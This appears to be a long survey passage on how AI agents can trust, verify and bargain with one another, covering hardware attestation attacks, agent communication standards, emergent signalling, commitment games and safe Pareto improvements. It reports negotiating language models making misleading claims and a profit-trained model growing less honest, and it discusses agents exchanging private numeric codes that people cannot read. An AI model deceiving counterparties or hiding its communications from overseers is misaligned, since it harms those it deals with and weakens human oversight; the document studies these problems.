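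- *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the secret key that an Intel chip uses for attestation. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, this took 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment.
- *TEE.fail*, from the same two universities, extended the attack to servers with a newer type of memory. It defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and the researchers ran programs outside the protected hardware that still passed Nvidia's attestation check.

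A stolen attestation key does more damage than a data leak, because whoever holds it can sign false statements about which program is running. The buyer could receive a valid attestation for FairBot while the supplier's server runs a program that always defects.

According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), such physical attacks remain outside what the company's protections cover. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Schneier objects that enclaves exist precisely to protect against people with physical access. The objection is especially strong here because the supplier, which has a motive to cheat, may own the server that runs its agent and so have the opportunity. An independent data centre could host the agent instead, but the buyer would then have to trust the data centre's staff.

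WireTap also provides a real example of how code that works as written can give the wrong result when its evidence is false. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could fake proofs of storage on Crust, a blockchain storage system. The network could then accept that a computer was storing files it did not have. The delivery contract would pay out on a forged report in the same way.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

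On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of AI models they had not yet released had led each company to weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. These methods were flawed from the start, because the problem lies in the mathematics behind them. The two companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

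The statement adds that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment that the results in those papers have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

Nobody has named the affected algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether they include the signature algorithms used for attestations, bank websites or blockchains. Matishak and Martin report that on 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several cryptographic methods, some of which also secure websites, sign software or protect cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken them.

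The harm from such a discovery depends on which property fails and when. If someone breaks a scheme's binding after Alice has opened her commitment, it is too late for her to cheat, but breaking its hiding lets Bob read every unopened commitment he has kept. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A supplier that wants its records to stay private for decades should therefore prefer a scheme like Pedersen's, in which no amount of computing power reveals the value. Anyone who can forge a bank's signature can also produce backdated records.

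Anthropic and OpenAI note that people come to trust cryptographic systems after repeated attempts to break them have failed. The assumption behind a proof therefore rests on a track record, much as confidence in an established supplier does. But a supplier, unlike a hash function, can behave reliably until an order is valuable enough to be worth cheating on.

### When the counterpart controls every input

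To verify a chip's signature, the buyer's agent needs the manufacturer's genuine public key. If the supplier controls everything the agent receives, it can substitute its own key and sign whatever it likes. Alice has even more control if she runs Bob's agent on her own computer. She can save a copy before a coin flip, hear the agent's call, and restart the copy until it calls wrongly. An agent that calls at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row, so Alice can almost always win within ten tries without breaking the commitment scheme.

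AI models are in a similar position with their developers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans have a lot of control over an AI's memories and sensory inputs and habitually test AIs on made-up scenarios, so a model may mistake a genuine offer for another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that developers have in some way selected all the information a model has ever seen, although they cannot choose freely if they want a useful model that understands the world. An agent that can explore the internet is harder to fool, because a deceiver would have to fake far more information and keep it all consistent.

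A cryptographic proof cannot help an agent if the other party also supplies the tools for checking it. Forethought proposes that a company instead adopt specific commitments about honesty, so that its models can believe its honest offers. A model that accepts such an offer is still trusting the company to be honest.

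## Formal messages and the question of sincerity

Cryptography can show the buyer who sent a message and that nobody has changed it, but the buyer still has to decide how to interpret it. If the supplier's agent sends a record containing the word "inform" and a delivery date, the agent may be making a claim that could be sincere or insincere, or may only be sending data.

Engineers had to take a position on this in the 1990s, when they wrote the first *agent communication languages*, standard sets of message types for programs from different makers. They borrowed from speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking, which Austin began. Each message has a type, such as a request, and content, such as the order it concerns.

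### A standard that requires belief

One of the best-known languages came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association in Geneva. In its standard, FIPA (2002) defines 22 message types by what the sender believes and intends. An agent may send "inform" only if

1. it believes that the content is true,
2. it intends the receiver to believe it too, and
3. it does not think that the receiver already has a view on the matter.

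FIPA describes a sender that meets the first two conditions as sincere. In an annex, it calls the same requirement of belief a "sincerity condition" when explaining a related message, "confirm". An agent that uses any of these message types must follow the definition, so sending one insincerely violates the standard.

The standard treats promises the same way. To "agree" to a request is, by definition, to inform the other agent that one intends to carry it out. If the supplier agrees to ship on Friday, it has reported an intention, but nothing in the standard makes it act on that intention. Passing on somebody else's statement can also require belief. A broker's agent may inform the buyer of what the supplier said only if the broker's agent also believes it. If it doesn't, it may only report that the supplier wants the buyer to be informed.

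The receiver of an "inform" message is entitled to conclude that the sender believes the content. According to FIPA, whether the receiver believes it too depends on its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability. But the formal model already assumes sincerity. Every agent in the model believes that the sender of a message meets the conditions for sending it, so an agent that strictly followed the logic would think that a liar believed its own lie. FIPA could answer that a lie is not really an "inform" message, but then the receiver would be unable to tell whether a message it received was an "inform" message.

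### Why nobody could test for it

The definition of "inform" works like a specification for software, and engineers normally check a program against its specification. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, argued that they could not check agents against this definition, because nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs and intentions FIPA describes to a program. Two agents might both send "the goods are in stock", one after checking a database and the other because its author typed that sentence into the code. The standard gives an inspector no way to determine which of them believes it.

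Wooldridge's alternative replaces belief with a notion of knowledge from theoretical computer science. A program knows something if that thing is true in every possible situation where the program would be in its current state. Suppose the supplier's program keeps a stock counter. If the warehouse holds goods in every situation where the counter is above zero, a program with a counter above zero knows that there are goods and may send "inform". If a thief can empty the shelves without changing the counter, the program doesn't know that there are goods, even when the shelves are full.

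An inspector who has the code and a model of everything it interacts with can check this by proof. But only true statements can be known in this sense, so a program breaks the rule whether it lies or makes an honest mistake, and the definition requires truth without requiring sincerity.

In *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, Wooldridge (2000) described the aim as a language in which an independent observer could determine whether an agent follows the rules. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, including Wooldridge, 2011) instead defines messages for a programming language in which an agent's beliefs are explicit entries in its memory. That makes "believes" precise for someone who can read the memory, but the buyer usually can't read the supplier's.

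### Obligations in place of beliefs

The computer scientist Munindar Singh thought it was a mistake to define a public act by private states. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, he points out that someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they meant by it, and that pressing "submit" on a shopping page authorises a charge on the customer's card. He therefore defines each message by the *social commitments* it creates, which are obligations that one agent owes another within some group. These obligations restrict an agent's later choices only if the group penalises breaking them.

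Singh takes the obligations directly from Habermas's three validity claims. The table shows what the supplier takes on with two kinds of message.

| Validity claim | "Inform": the goods are in stock | "Promise": the goods will arrive on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The goods are in stock | The goods will arrive on Friday |
| Sincerity | The supplier believes that they are in stock | The supplier intends to deliver them |
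| Rightness, which Singh calls "practical" | The supplier has reason to know this | The supplier is able to make it happen |

The supplier owes the first two to the buyer and the third to the group as a whole. An observer can record who owes what and check each agent's behavior against that record without examining how any agent works internally.

Singh keeps Habermas's idea that a speaker makes all three claims publicly and that a listener may challenge each one. Sincerity is therefore still an obligation, but Singh concedes that agents in an open system cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere, and he intends only the other two obligations to be used for building and checking protocols. He changes rightness more, because a buyer could tell Habermas's sales manager that she had no authority to promise delivery, whereas Singh's promise commits the supplier only to being able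 to deliver. Singh still requires authority for other messages, such as those that give permission.

Singh also admits that Habermas would object to treating messages one at a time. The two differ further, because Habermas requires a challenged speaker to give reasons that the listener can accept, while in Singh's scheme a challenge ends when somebody checks the fact or an authority rules on it. He suggests that this authority could be a leader, possibly one elected by the agents. A market could run on such rules without anyone being sincere, which favours the bypass claim. But its members would have to accept the authority's rulings, and a defender of the relocation claim would look for the presuppositions in that acceptance.

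### Signals that acquire a meaning

FIPA and Singh both start from words whose meanings a committee has fixed. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis showed that signals can acquire meaning without a committee or any earlier language. He was answering the objection that people could not have created language by agreement, since they would already have needed a language to reach that agreement.

Suppose an order is equally likely to be ready or late. The supplier's agent sees which it is and then sends one of two meaningless signals, A or B. The buyer's agent sees only the signal and either sends a truck or waits. Both agents get 1 if the buyer's agent sends a truck for a ready order or waits when the order is late, and 0 otherwise. Each agent has four possible rules, and the table gives the average payoff to both.

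| Supplier's rule | Truck on A, wait on B | Wait on A, truck on B | Always truck | Always wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if ready, B if late | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B if ready, A if late | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two pairs of rules that earn 1 are Nash equilibria, which Lewis called *signalling systems*. A means "ready" in one and "late" in the other. Each is a convention in his sense, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, though a different one would have served as well. In four other equilibria, the supplier always sends the same signal, the buyer ignores it, and both earn 0.5 on average.

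Lewis's players reason about what to expect of each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that signalling systems can also arise among players that don't reason at all, if successful behaviour spreads. Imagine a population in which every agent plays both roles equally often. A share x follows the first signalling system and the rest follow the second. Two agents with the same system score 1 when they meet, and two with different systems score 0, so the average score is x for the first group and 1 − x for the second. If each group grows in proportion to its score, the share in the next generation is

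x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

The first group grows from 51% to 52% after one generation, about 54% after two and more than 99% after seven. A small chance difference at the start determines what A means, and from then on the buyer can learn everything it needs to know from the signal. If most orders are ready, though, a population can get stuck without meaningful signals. For example, when 90% are ready, a buyer that always sends the truck already averages 0.9.

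No agent in this population believes anything or owes anyone the truth. An agent that sends the wrong signal simply loses a point.

### When interests diverge

That penalty disappears if the supplier can profit from a wrong signal. Suppose it collects a waiting fee, worth g, whenever a truck comes for a late order. Under the first signalling system, a supplier with a late order gets 1 by sending B and g by sending A. If g is below 1, it still sends B, so the signals remain informative despite some conflict of interest. If g is above 1, it sends A every time, and the buyer learns nothing from the signal, just as Sally's employer learned nothing from her claim to be able.

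Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether learning agents would behave in this way. Two neural networks had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each was given only its own values for the items. They took turns, and both got nothing if the turns ran out before they agreed. One channel carried proposed divisions, which were binding if accepted, and another carried cheap talk in strings of arbitrary symbols.

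Networks that each learned to maximise their own reward made good use of the proposals but not of the symbols. With symbols alone they achieved 75% of the highest possible joint reward, no better than the 77% with no channel. With both channels they reached 87%. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. When the researchers instead rewarded both networks for the sum of their gains, they reached 99% with symbols alone, compared with 95% with no channel. Cao and colleagues suspected that the self-interested networks did badly partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish the other for a misleading message.

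The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports a similar failure of cheap talk among self-interested agents in games played over many steps. Unlike those experiments, *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varied the degree of conflict, as the waiting fee does, using a modified sender-receiver game. Standard learning methods produced communication even between partial competitors, and the agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more.

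### Models that already have a language

Language models learn words from human text, so they do not have to invent their own signals. On its first day, a supplier's agent can therefore mislead the buyer with words that the buyer's agent already understands.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In each round the buyer and the seller both named a price and wrote a message, so they had a binding and a non-binding channel, like the networks in the 2018 experiment. Each had a secret price limit, though in some conditions one side knew the other's. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also judged the negotiations. It saw both limits and all the messages, and scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest).

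When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 on a scale where 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller with a limit of $1.29, for example, called $1.95 a fair price. The side that knew less was a little too trusting, but it still got the better deal despite the misleading talk. Buyers running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the gains from trade when they did not know the seller's limit, compared with 52% when both sides knew everything. The researchers attribute this to the informed side giving way to the uninformed side's extreme opening offers.

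That changed when the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with profit as its only reward. It got better prices and became less honest, by up to 0.72 points when it learned to sell. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. When the model learned both roles by playing against itself, its messages remained bland pleasantries, and the harm came from offers beyond what the other side could afford.

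Miceli-Barone and colleagues add in a footnote that they use words such as "lying" and "believing" metaphorically. The judge could compare each message with the price limit in the agent's instructions, so it did not need to settle whether a model believes anything. This comparison is a workable substitute for sincerity and avoids the objection to FIPA's standard, but it requires access to the agent's instructions, which a real buyer does not have.

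The comparison also doesn't show whether an agent intended to deceive. Shi and colleagues used a language model to grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements on a five-level scale, from no mention of the announcement to explicit strategic thought about breaking it. They concluded that most of this behaviour looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deception. This evidence is limited because written reasoning may omit what drives a model's choice and because the researchers had assigned the announcements. Still, if an agent's announcement plays no part in its decision, calling the announcement insincere means little more than that it poorly predicted what the agent did.

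A system can also check a proposed deal rather than the agents' claims about it. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), negotiating models made misleading claims and contradictory decisions, and an automatic safeguard could block a trade before it went through. It blocked 13 attempts, 8 when the agents had the least information, 5 when they had rough information and none when they had all of it. Blocking limits the damage but leaves both sides without a deal, so the paper concludes that agents also need to examine each other's assertions.

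### What current protocols check

The protocols that companies introduced for AI agents in 2025 specify the form of a message and leave most of its meaning to ordinary language. This approach differs from both FIPA's and Singh's.

Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could give each other tasks. Each agent has a card, a file that lists its skills, address and accepted login methods, and its operator can sign it. Messages contain text, files or structured data, and every task has a status such as "working" or "completed". A2A has no equivalent of "inform" or "agree". An agent that sets a task to "completed" tells the other side that the work is done, but the protocol does not check whether it is.

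Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, deals with purchases. A merchant signs a cart that lists the goods and the price, and the customer signs to approve it. Customers who will be absent can sign their conditions in advance, including a plain-language description of what they want. x402, introduced the same year by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, covers only the payment. A website answers a request with a price, and the agent sends a signed payment to get access.

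| Protocol | What the other side can check | What depends on words |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Who operates the agent and whether it may connect | What the agent can do, what its messages mean, whether it has done the work |
| AP2 | That the customer authorised the purchase and the merchant offered this price | Whether the goods fit their description, and what an absent customer wanted |
| x402 | That the payment is valid | Whether the content is worth paying for |

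A signature on a cart resembles Singh's auction bid. It authorises the payment even if the customer was not paying attention, so neither side needs to know what the other had in mind. The bypass claim fits this step well, but not the supplier's statement that a component meets the specification, which reaches the buyer as text under A2A or as a product description under AP2. The signature shows who made the statement, which helps if the buyer later seeks compensation. When ordering, the buyer's agent can judge the statement no better than it could without a protocol, unless it also asks for the kinds of proof and attestation that CCTI is working on.

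### Messages without words

Agents can also communicate without text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems in which agents send each other lists of numbers. At every step, an agent's network takes in what the agent observes and the lists it has just received, then outputs an action and a new list. Training adjusts all the networks together to increase a shared reward, so the numbers come to carry whatever information helps with the task. Researchers have also fed the internal activations of one language model directly into another, so the first model doesn't have to put them into words.

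These lists are signals in Lewis's sense, with far more than two to choose from. They get their meaning from use, and the shared reward removes any motive to mislead. A buyer and a supplier don't share a reward, and neither would let the other retrain its network, so the method suits agents that belong to one company better than agents that trade with each other.

The *Guide* regards private codes like this as undesirable for language-model agents because people should be able to read what agents tell one another. One reason is that companies may need the messages to settle disputes. If goods promised for Friday don't arrive, the buyer can point to the text message that gave the date. If the agents had exchanged lists of numbers instead, the buyer could prove that the supplier had sent them but might find nobody who could say what date they gave.

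## Choosing an equilibrium before a commitment can bind

An agent that can bind itself, whether by readable code or by a deposit, still has to choose what to commit to. Once each side's commitment can depend on the other's, the trade between the buyer and the supplier has many equilibria, and the two sides disagree about which is best. The choice looked easy earlier because the trade seemed to have one cooperative outcome, in which each side gets 2.

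### The commitment folk theorem

A *folk theorem* is a result showing that almost any outcome the players could accept is an equilibrium. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proved one for program games. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved a more general one for *commitment devices*, which choose a player's action based on the other player's device. A commitment device can be a program, a contract, or a lawyer with fixed instructions.

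According to the theorem, every outcome that meets two conditions is an equilibrium for some pair of devices. The outcome must be *feasible*, meaning that some combination of actions, possibly chosen by lottery, produces it. It must also be *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least its floor, the lowest payoff the other player can force on it (1 in the trade).

Tennenholtz's proof extends the code-matching program by adding a target outcome and a punishment to its text. If both sides submit the same text, each program plays its strategy for the target outcome. If the other side's text differs, the program plays the punishment, which limits that side to the payoff it can guarantee itself.

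For example, the text could have the supplier always ship and the buyer pay only half the time. The buyer averages 2.5 and the supplier 1. This is an equilibrium because if the supplier submits anything else, the buyer never pays and the supplier gets at most 1. Swapping the roles in the text gives the supplier 2.5 and the buyer 1, and other texts produce outcomes in between.

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only outcomes in which the players randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues also let them act on a joint lottery. Each device contains a target lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the targets match, the devices add the two numbers and use the part after the decimal point to determine the lottery's result. As with Blum's coin, the result is random if either side picks its number at random. If the targets differ, both sides play their fallback actions. In one game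 from Kalai and colleagues, Tennenholtz's programs can give both players an equal payoff of at most 3.125, while a joint lottery gives each 5.

The theorem also holds when the players have private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds devices that reveal this information only to certain other devices. A supplier could then disclose its costs only to a buyer whose device would not use that information against the supplier.

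These results show that conditional commitments can sustain almost any deal, but they don't show which deal to commit to. The problem of choosing one equilibrium when a game has several is called *equilibrium selection*. Kalai and colleagues compare it to an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one.

### Dividing 100

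Suppose the buyer and the supplier have earned 100 on a joint order and must divide it. Each submits a program that demands 40, 50 or 60 and accepts nothing less. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise they go to court, and each ends up with 20 after legal costs.

| | Supplier demands 40 | Supplier demands 50 | Supplier demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
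| **Buyer demands 50** | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |
| **Buyer demands 60** | 60, 40 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

The buyer's payoff comes first. The three outcomes that use up the whole 100 are all Nash equilibria. For instance, if the supplier demands 60, the buyer does best to demand 40, since demanding more leads to court. If the buyer demands 40, the supplier does best to demand 60.

Now suppose the supplier thinks that the buyer will demand 40 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4. Its expected payoffs are

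- 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 from demanding 60;
- 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 from demanding 50;
- 40 from demanding 40.

The supplier therefore demands 60. If the buyer has the same belief about the supplier, it also demands 60, and both get 20 even though neither has miscalculated. Verification does not help, because each side can prove that its program will never back down.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that this can happen even when the programs read each other's code. Its example is about scheduling a meeting, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose the supplier expects the buyer to submit a program that demands 40 if the other program always demands 60, and demands 60 otherwise. That would be a sensible choice, since it gets 60 from anyone who will yield and yields to anyone who won't. The supplier's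 best reply is a program that always demands 60. If the buyer also expects the supplier to submit the conditional program, both submit programs that demand 60 regardless of the code they read.

### Commitment races

A buyer that sees the supplier has irrevocably committed to demanding 60 can do no better than demand 40. Whoever commits first can therefore get 60, and researchers call the resulting rush to commit a *commitment race*. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes how such a race can lead to incompatible demands. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% during that delay.

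The supplier could try to avoid this by promising to withdraw its demand if the buyer has made an incompatible one, but a buyer that knows this can demand 60 and wait for the supplier to withdraw. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the agenda and studies conflict between AI systems, gives this as a reason an agent might keep its commitment unconditional.

An agent might refuse to find out what the other has committed to. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni explains that committing early helps only if it can influence the other side. A supplier that avoids learning about the buyer's commitments therefore gives the buyer less reason to commit early. But the buyer can do the same, and then each commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

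In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why capable agents would not simply ensure their demands are compatible, and examines three ways they might try.

The buyer could look at the supplier's program before choosing its own, but the supplier can anticipate this and write a program that demands 60 from a buyer that looked and 50 from one that did not. A buyer that looks is then certain to get 40. A buyer that commits to 50 without looking gets 50 from this program, but 20 from a supplier that demands 60 from everyone. The buyer does better not to look if it thinks the chance of meeting the first kind of supplier is above two thirds. This depends on the supplier being able to detect that the buyer looked, so a server that kept visits secret would make looking safer.

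The buyer could instead write a program that demands 50 and drops to 40 if demanding 50 would cause a clash. But the supplier's program can read this instruction and demand 60 from any program that contains it.

Finally, the two agents might rely on reasoning alike. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent that knows that another reasons exactly as it does can treat its own decision as settling the other's, so both would choose 50. DiGiovanni replies that sharing a decision theory is not enough, because the agents can still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different computational shortcuts. DiGiovanni had already argued in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that AI systems face no strong pressure to adopt the same bargaining procedure.

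DiGiovanni acknowledges that none of this makes a clash inevitable. But it casts doubt on the usual assumption that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, because that requires each to predict the other correctly, and here each may prefer not to find out what the other will do. DiGiovanni argues that agents may not be able to rely on each other's past behaviour for these predictions, because the record may come from lower-stakes dealings and the other agent may since have changed its mind about how people bargain. This is a good argument for rare, high-stakes negotiations, but it is weaker for companies that trade every week, because their agents would have plenty of relevant evidence.

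### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents that want to be fair can also clash. In the division of 100, the two sides are in the same position, so an equal split is an obvious compromise. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies bargains in which the sides are in different positions. One of its examples, adapted to the buyer and the supplier, is a choice between two delivery schedules. Weekly deliveries are worth 4 to the buyer and 1 to the supplier, and monthly deliveries are worth 2 to each. If the two sides insist on different schedules, both get nothing.

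| Principle | What it maximises | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | Weekly, with 5 against 4 |
| Egalitarian | The payoff of the worse-off side | Monthly, with 2 against 1 |
| Nash | The product of the gains | A coin toss, with 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 against 4 for either schedule |

A fourth principle, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here it also recommends the coin toss, which gives each side 75% of its best outcome. In other bargains it differs from the Nash solution. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that cooperation can fail if one side favours the Nash solution and the other favours Kalai–Smorodinsky, even when everyone's payoffs are known.

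Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning agents that different trainers might have produced separately. In games with a single cooperative outcome, agents that had never played each other typically cooperated. In the asymmetric bargains, they did slightly worse when they followed the same principle of fairness and much worse when they followed different ones. Some agents mistook the other's principle for cheating and punished it.

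The researchers then built agents that accept several principles and switch when they notice that the other side is following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no principle in common. But an agent that accepts two principles ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The buyer that drops its demand to 40 has the same problem, though here all the agents mean to be fair.

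### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the disagreement in place and makes clashes less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* introduced *safe* Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off, whatever strategies the agents would have used.

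The buyer and the supplier could agree, for example, that if their demands clash, they will use quick arbitration, which leaves each side with 30, instead of going to court, which leaves each with 20. Nothing changes if their demands are compatible, and the two sides don't have to agree on a fair split. Similarly, two countries heading for war over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

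In a program game, the agents can do this with *renegotiation programs*. Each contains a default program, such as "always demand 60", and a proposal for what to do after a clash. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, follow the default.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If their demands are compatible, carry them out.
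4. If they clash and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out that improvement. Otherwise, follow the defaults.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well by adding such a proposal to its program, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish it for offering to renegotiate. A renegotiation program is also harder to exploit than one that backs down, because its offer applies only if the other side would have made the same demand without the offer. A supplier that demands more because of the offer is therefore no longer eligible for it.

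The two sides may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. The buyer might propose, for example, that every clash end in 60 for itself and 40 for the supplier. To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of results it would accept, which can depend on how the other program chooses its set. A fixed rule then picks a result from the overlap between the two sets. Under further assumptions about the players' beliefs, each side gets at least as much as in its least favourite *efficient* outcome, meaning an outcome that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the division example, this guarantees each side at least 40.

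The guarantee can be much weaker. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes two countries that can either divide a territory worth 100 however they like or fight a war that costs each 50. Each country's worst efficient outcome is to get none of the territory, so the guarantee protects it only from results worse than giving in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee holds for all the beliefs they allow. A side that thinks the other will probably give way may hold out for its favourite result in the renegotiation too.

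### Why cheaper clashes can lead to higher demands

Arbitration also changes the reasons for demanding 60 in the first place. Let p be the probability that the other side demands 40, and suppose that it otherwise demands 60. If each side gets c after a clash, demanding 60 is better than demanding 40 when

60p + c(1 − p) > 40, or p > (40 − c)/(60 − c).

With c at 20, p has to be above one half. With c at 30, it only has to be above one third.

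Suppose each side puts p at 0.4. If a clash leads to court, demanding 60 is worth 36 on average, so both demand 40 and get 40. With arbitration, demanding 60 is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42, so both demand 60, clash, and get 30. Arbitration was a safe improvement only if the demands stayed the same. Economists call this change in behavior *moral hazard*, as when drivers with good insurance take more risks.

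DiGiovanni's agenda expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it gives the other side no incentive to demand more. It offers two ways to make this condition precise:

- *Participation independence* means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement.
- *Foreknowledge independence* means that an agent demands the same amount as it would have done if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

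A supplier whose program demands 60 from every buyer satisfies participation independence, even if the supplier chose 60 only because it expected most buyers to accept arbitration, as in the example with p at 0.4. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and rules out choosing a demand for that reason. Researchers have not settled whether agents need the stricter condition, and DiGiovanni concedes that the case for it is less clear.

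The stricter condition is also harder to verify. A buyer can check participation independence by reading the supplier's program. Foreknowledge independence depends on what the supplier would have demanded if it had expected something else, and the code does not record that. The buyer would need evidence of how the designers chose the number, or would have to take their word for it. In the second case, the relocation claim would apply to a step that depends on the designers' sincerity.

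DiGiovanni suggests that a *surrogate goal* might avoid this. The designers make the agent care slightly more about a new goal than about the one they value, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent targets the new goal. If they do this before the agent sets its demands, the agent has something to lose from a conflict and no reason to inflate its demands. Other researchers are studying what the parties must be able to check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) examines safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify only after the event.

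### Whether talking first would help

People who had to divide 100 would normally talk before committing themselves. Kalai and colleagues think a buyer and a seller who can talk in the estate agent's office are fairly likely to sign the same contract, even though nothing they say is binding.

Joseph Farrell analysed such talk in a 1987 paper about two firms considering whether to enter a market with room for only one. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar game, in which two sides want the same indivisible item. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both insist or both yield, neither gets anything.

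Suppose nothing distinguishes the two sides, so both follow the same rule. In equilibrium, each insists with probability 0.6, and they settle the matter, with one insisting and the other yielding, 48% of the time. Now suppose both first announce simultaneously what they will do. If one announces that it will insist and the other that it will yield, they do so; otherwise, they play as before. Each then announces "I'll insist" with probability 9/13, and they settle the matter about 70% of the time. Each further round of announcements helps less, and the rate never exceeds 80%. Each side's average payoff never exceeds 2, the payoff for yielding when the other insists.

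Talk fails here because both sides can say "I'll insist." The statement is credible, since a speaker who is believed does best to carry it out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talk fails because promises like the supplier's promise to ship are not credible.

Robert Aumann raised a different doubt in 1990. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Even a player who intends to play safe wants the other to cooperate, since that brings 8 instead of 7, so the listener learns nothing about the speaker's plan from hearing "I'll cooperate." Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that this argument had merit but suspected that talking would still help.

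In *Is Talk Really Cheap?* (1993), the political theorist James Johnson argued that game theorists and followers of Habermas each had a gap that the other might help fill. Models of cheap talk leave open which equilibrium the speakers will reach. Habermas says that speech aimed at agreement has a binding force, but does not explain in enough detail how that force works.

In *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* (2001), the philosopher Joseph Heath drew a stronger conclusion, which runs roughly as follows:

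1. In a game with several equilibria, what it is rational for me to do depends on what you will do.
2. What you will do depends on what you expect of me, and the payoffs alone do not settle these expectations.
3. Talking does not settle them either if each of us treats the other's words as one more strategic move.
4. People nevertheless coordinate every day.
5. Something besides the pursuit of their own goals must therefore guide them, and Heath thinks that this is a set of shared norms, which people accept as reasons in themselves.

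Heath also doubts Habermas's attempt to derive the force of such norms from speech, so someone could accept Heath's argument without accepting that the norms come from speech.

### Focal points and conventions

A game theorist can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. He asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York with no agreed place, and many chose Grand Central Station. An equal split can stand out in the same way. If the supplier predicts that the buyer will demand 50, it does best to demand 50 too, whether or not it thinks either side owes the other an equal share.

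Lewis's conventions can do the same in a population like Skyrms's, where successful behaviour spreads without reasoning. If everyone demands 50, a newcomer that demands 40 gets 40 and one that demands 60 gets 20, so demanding 50 is stable.

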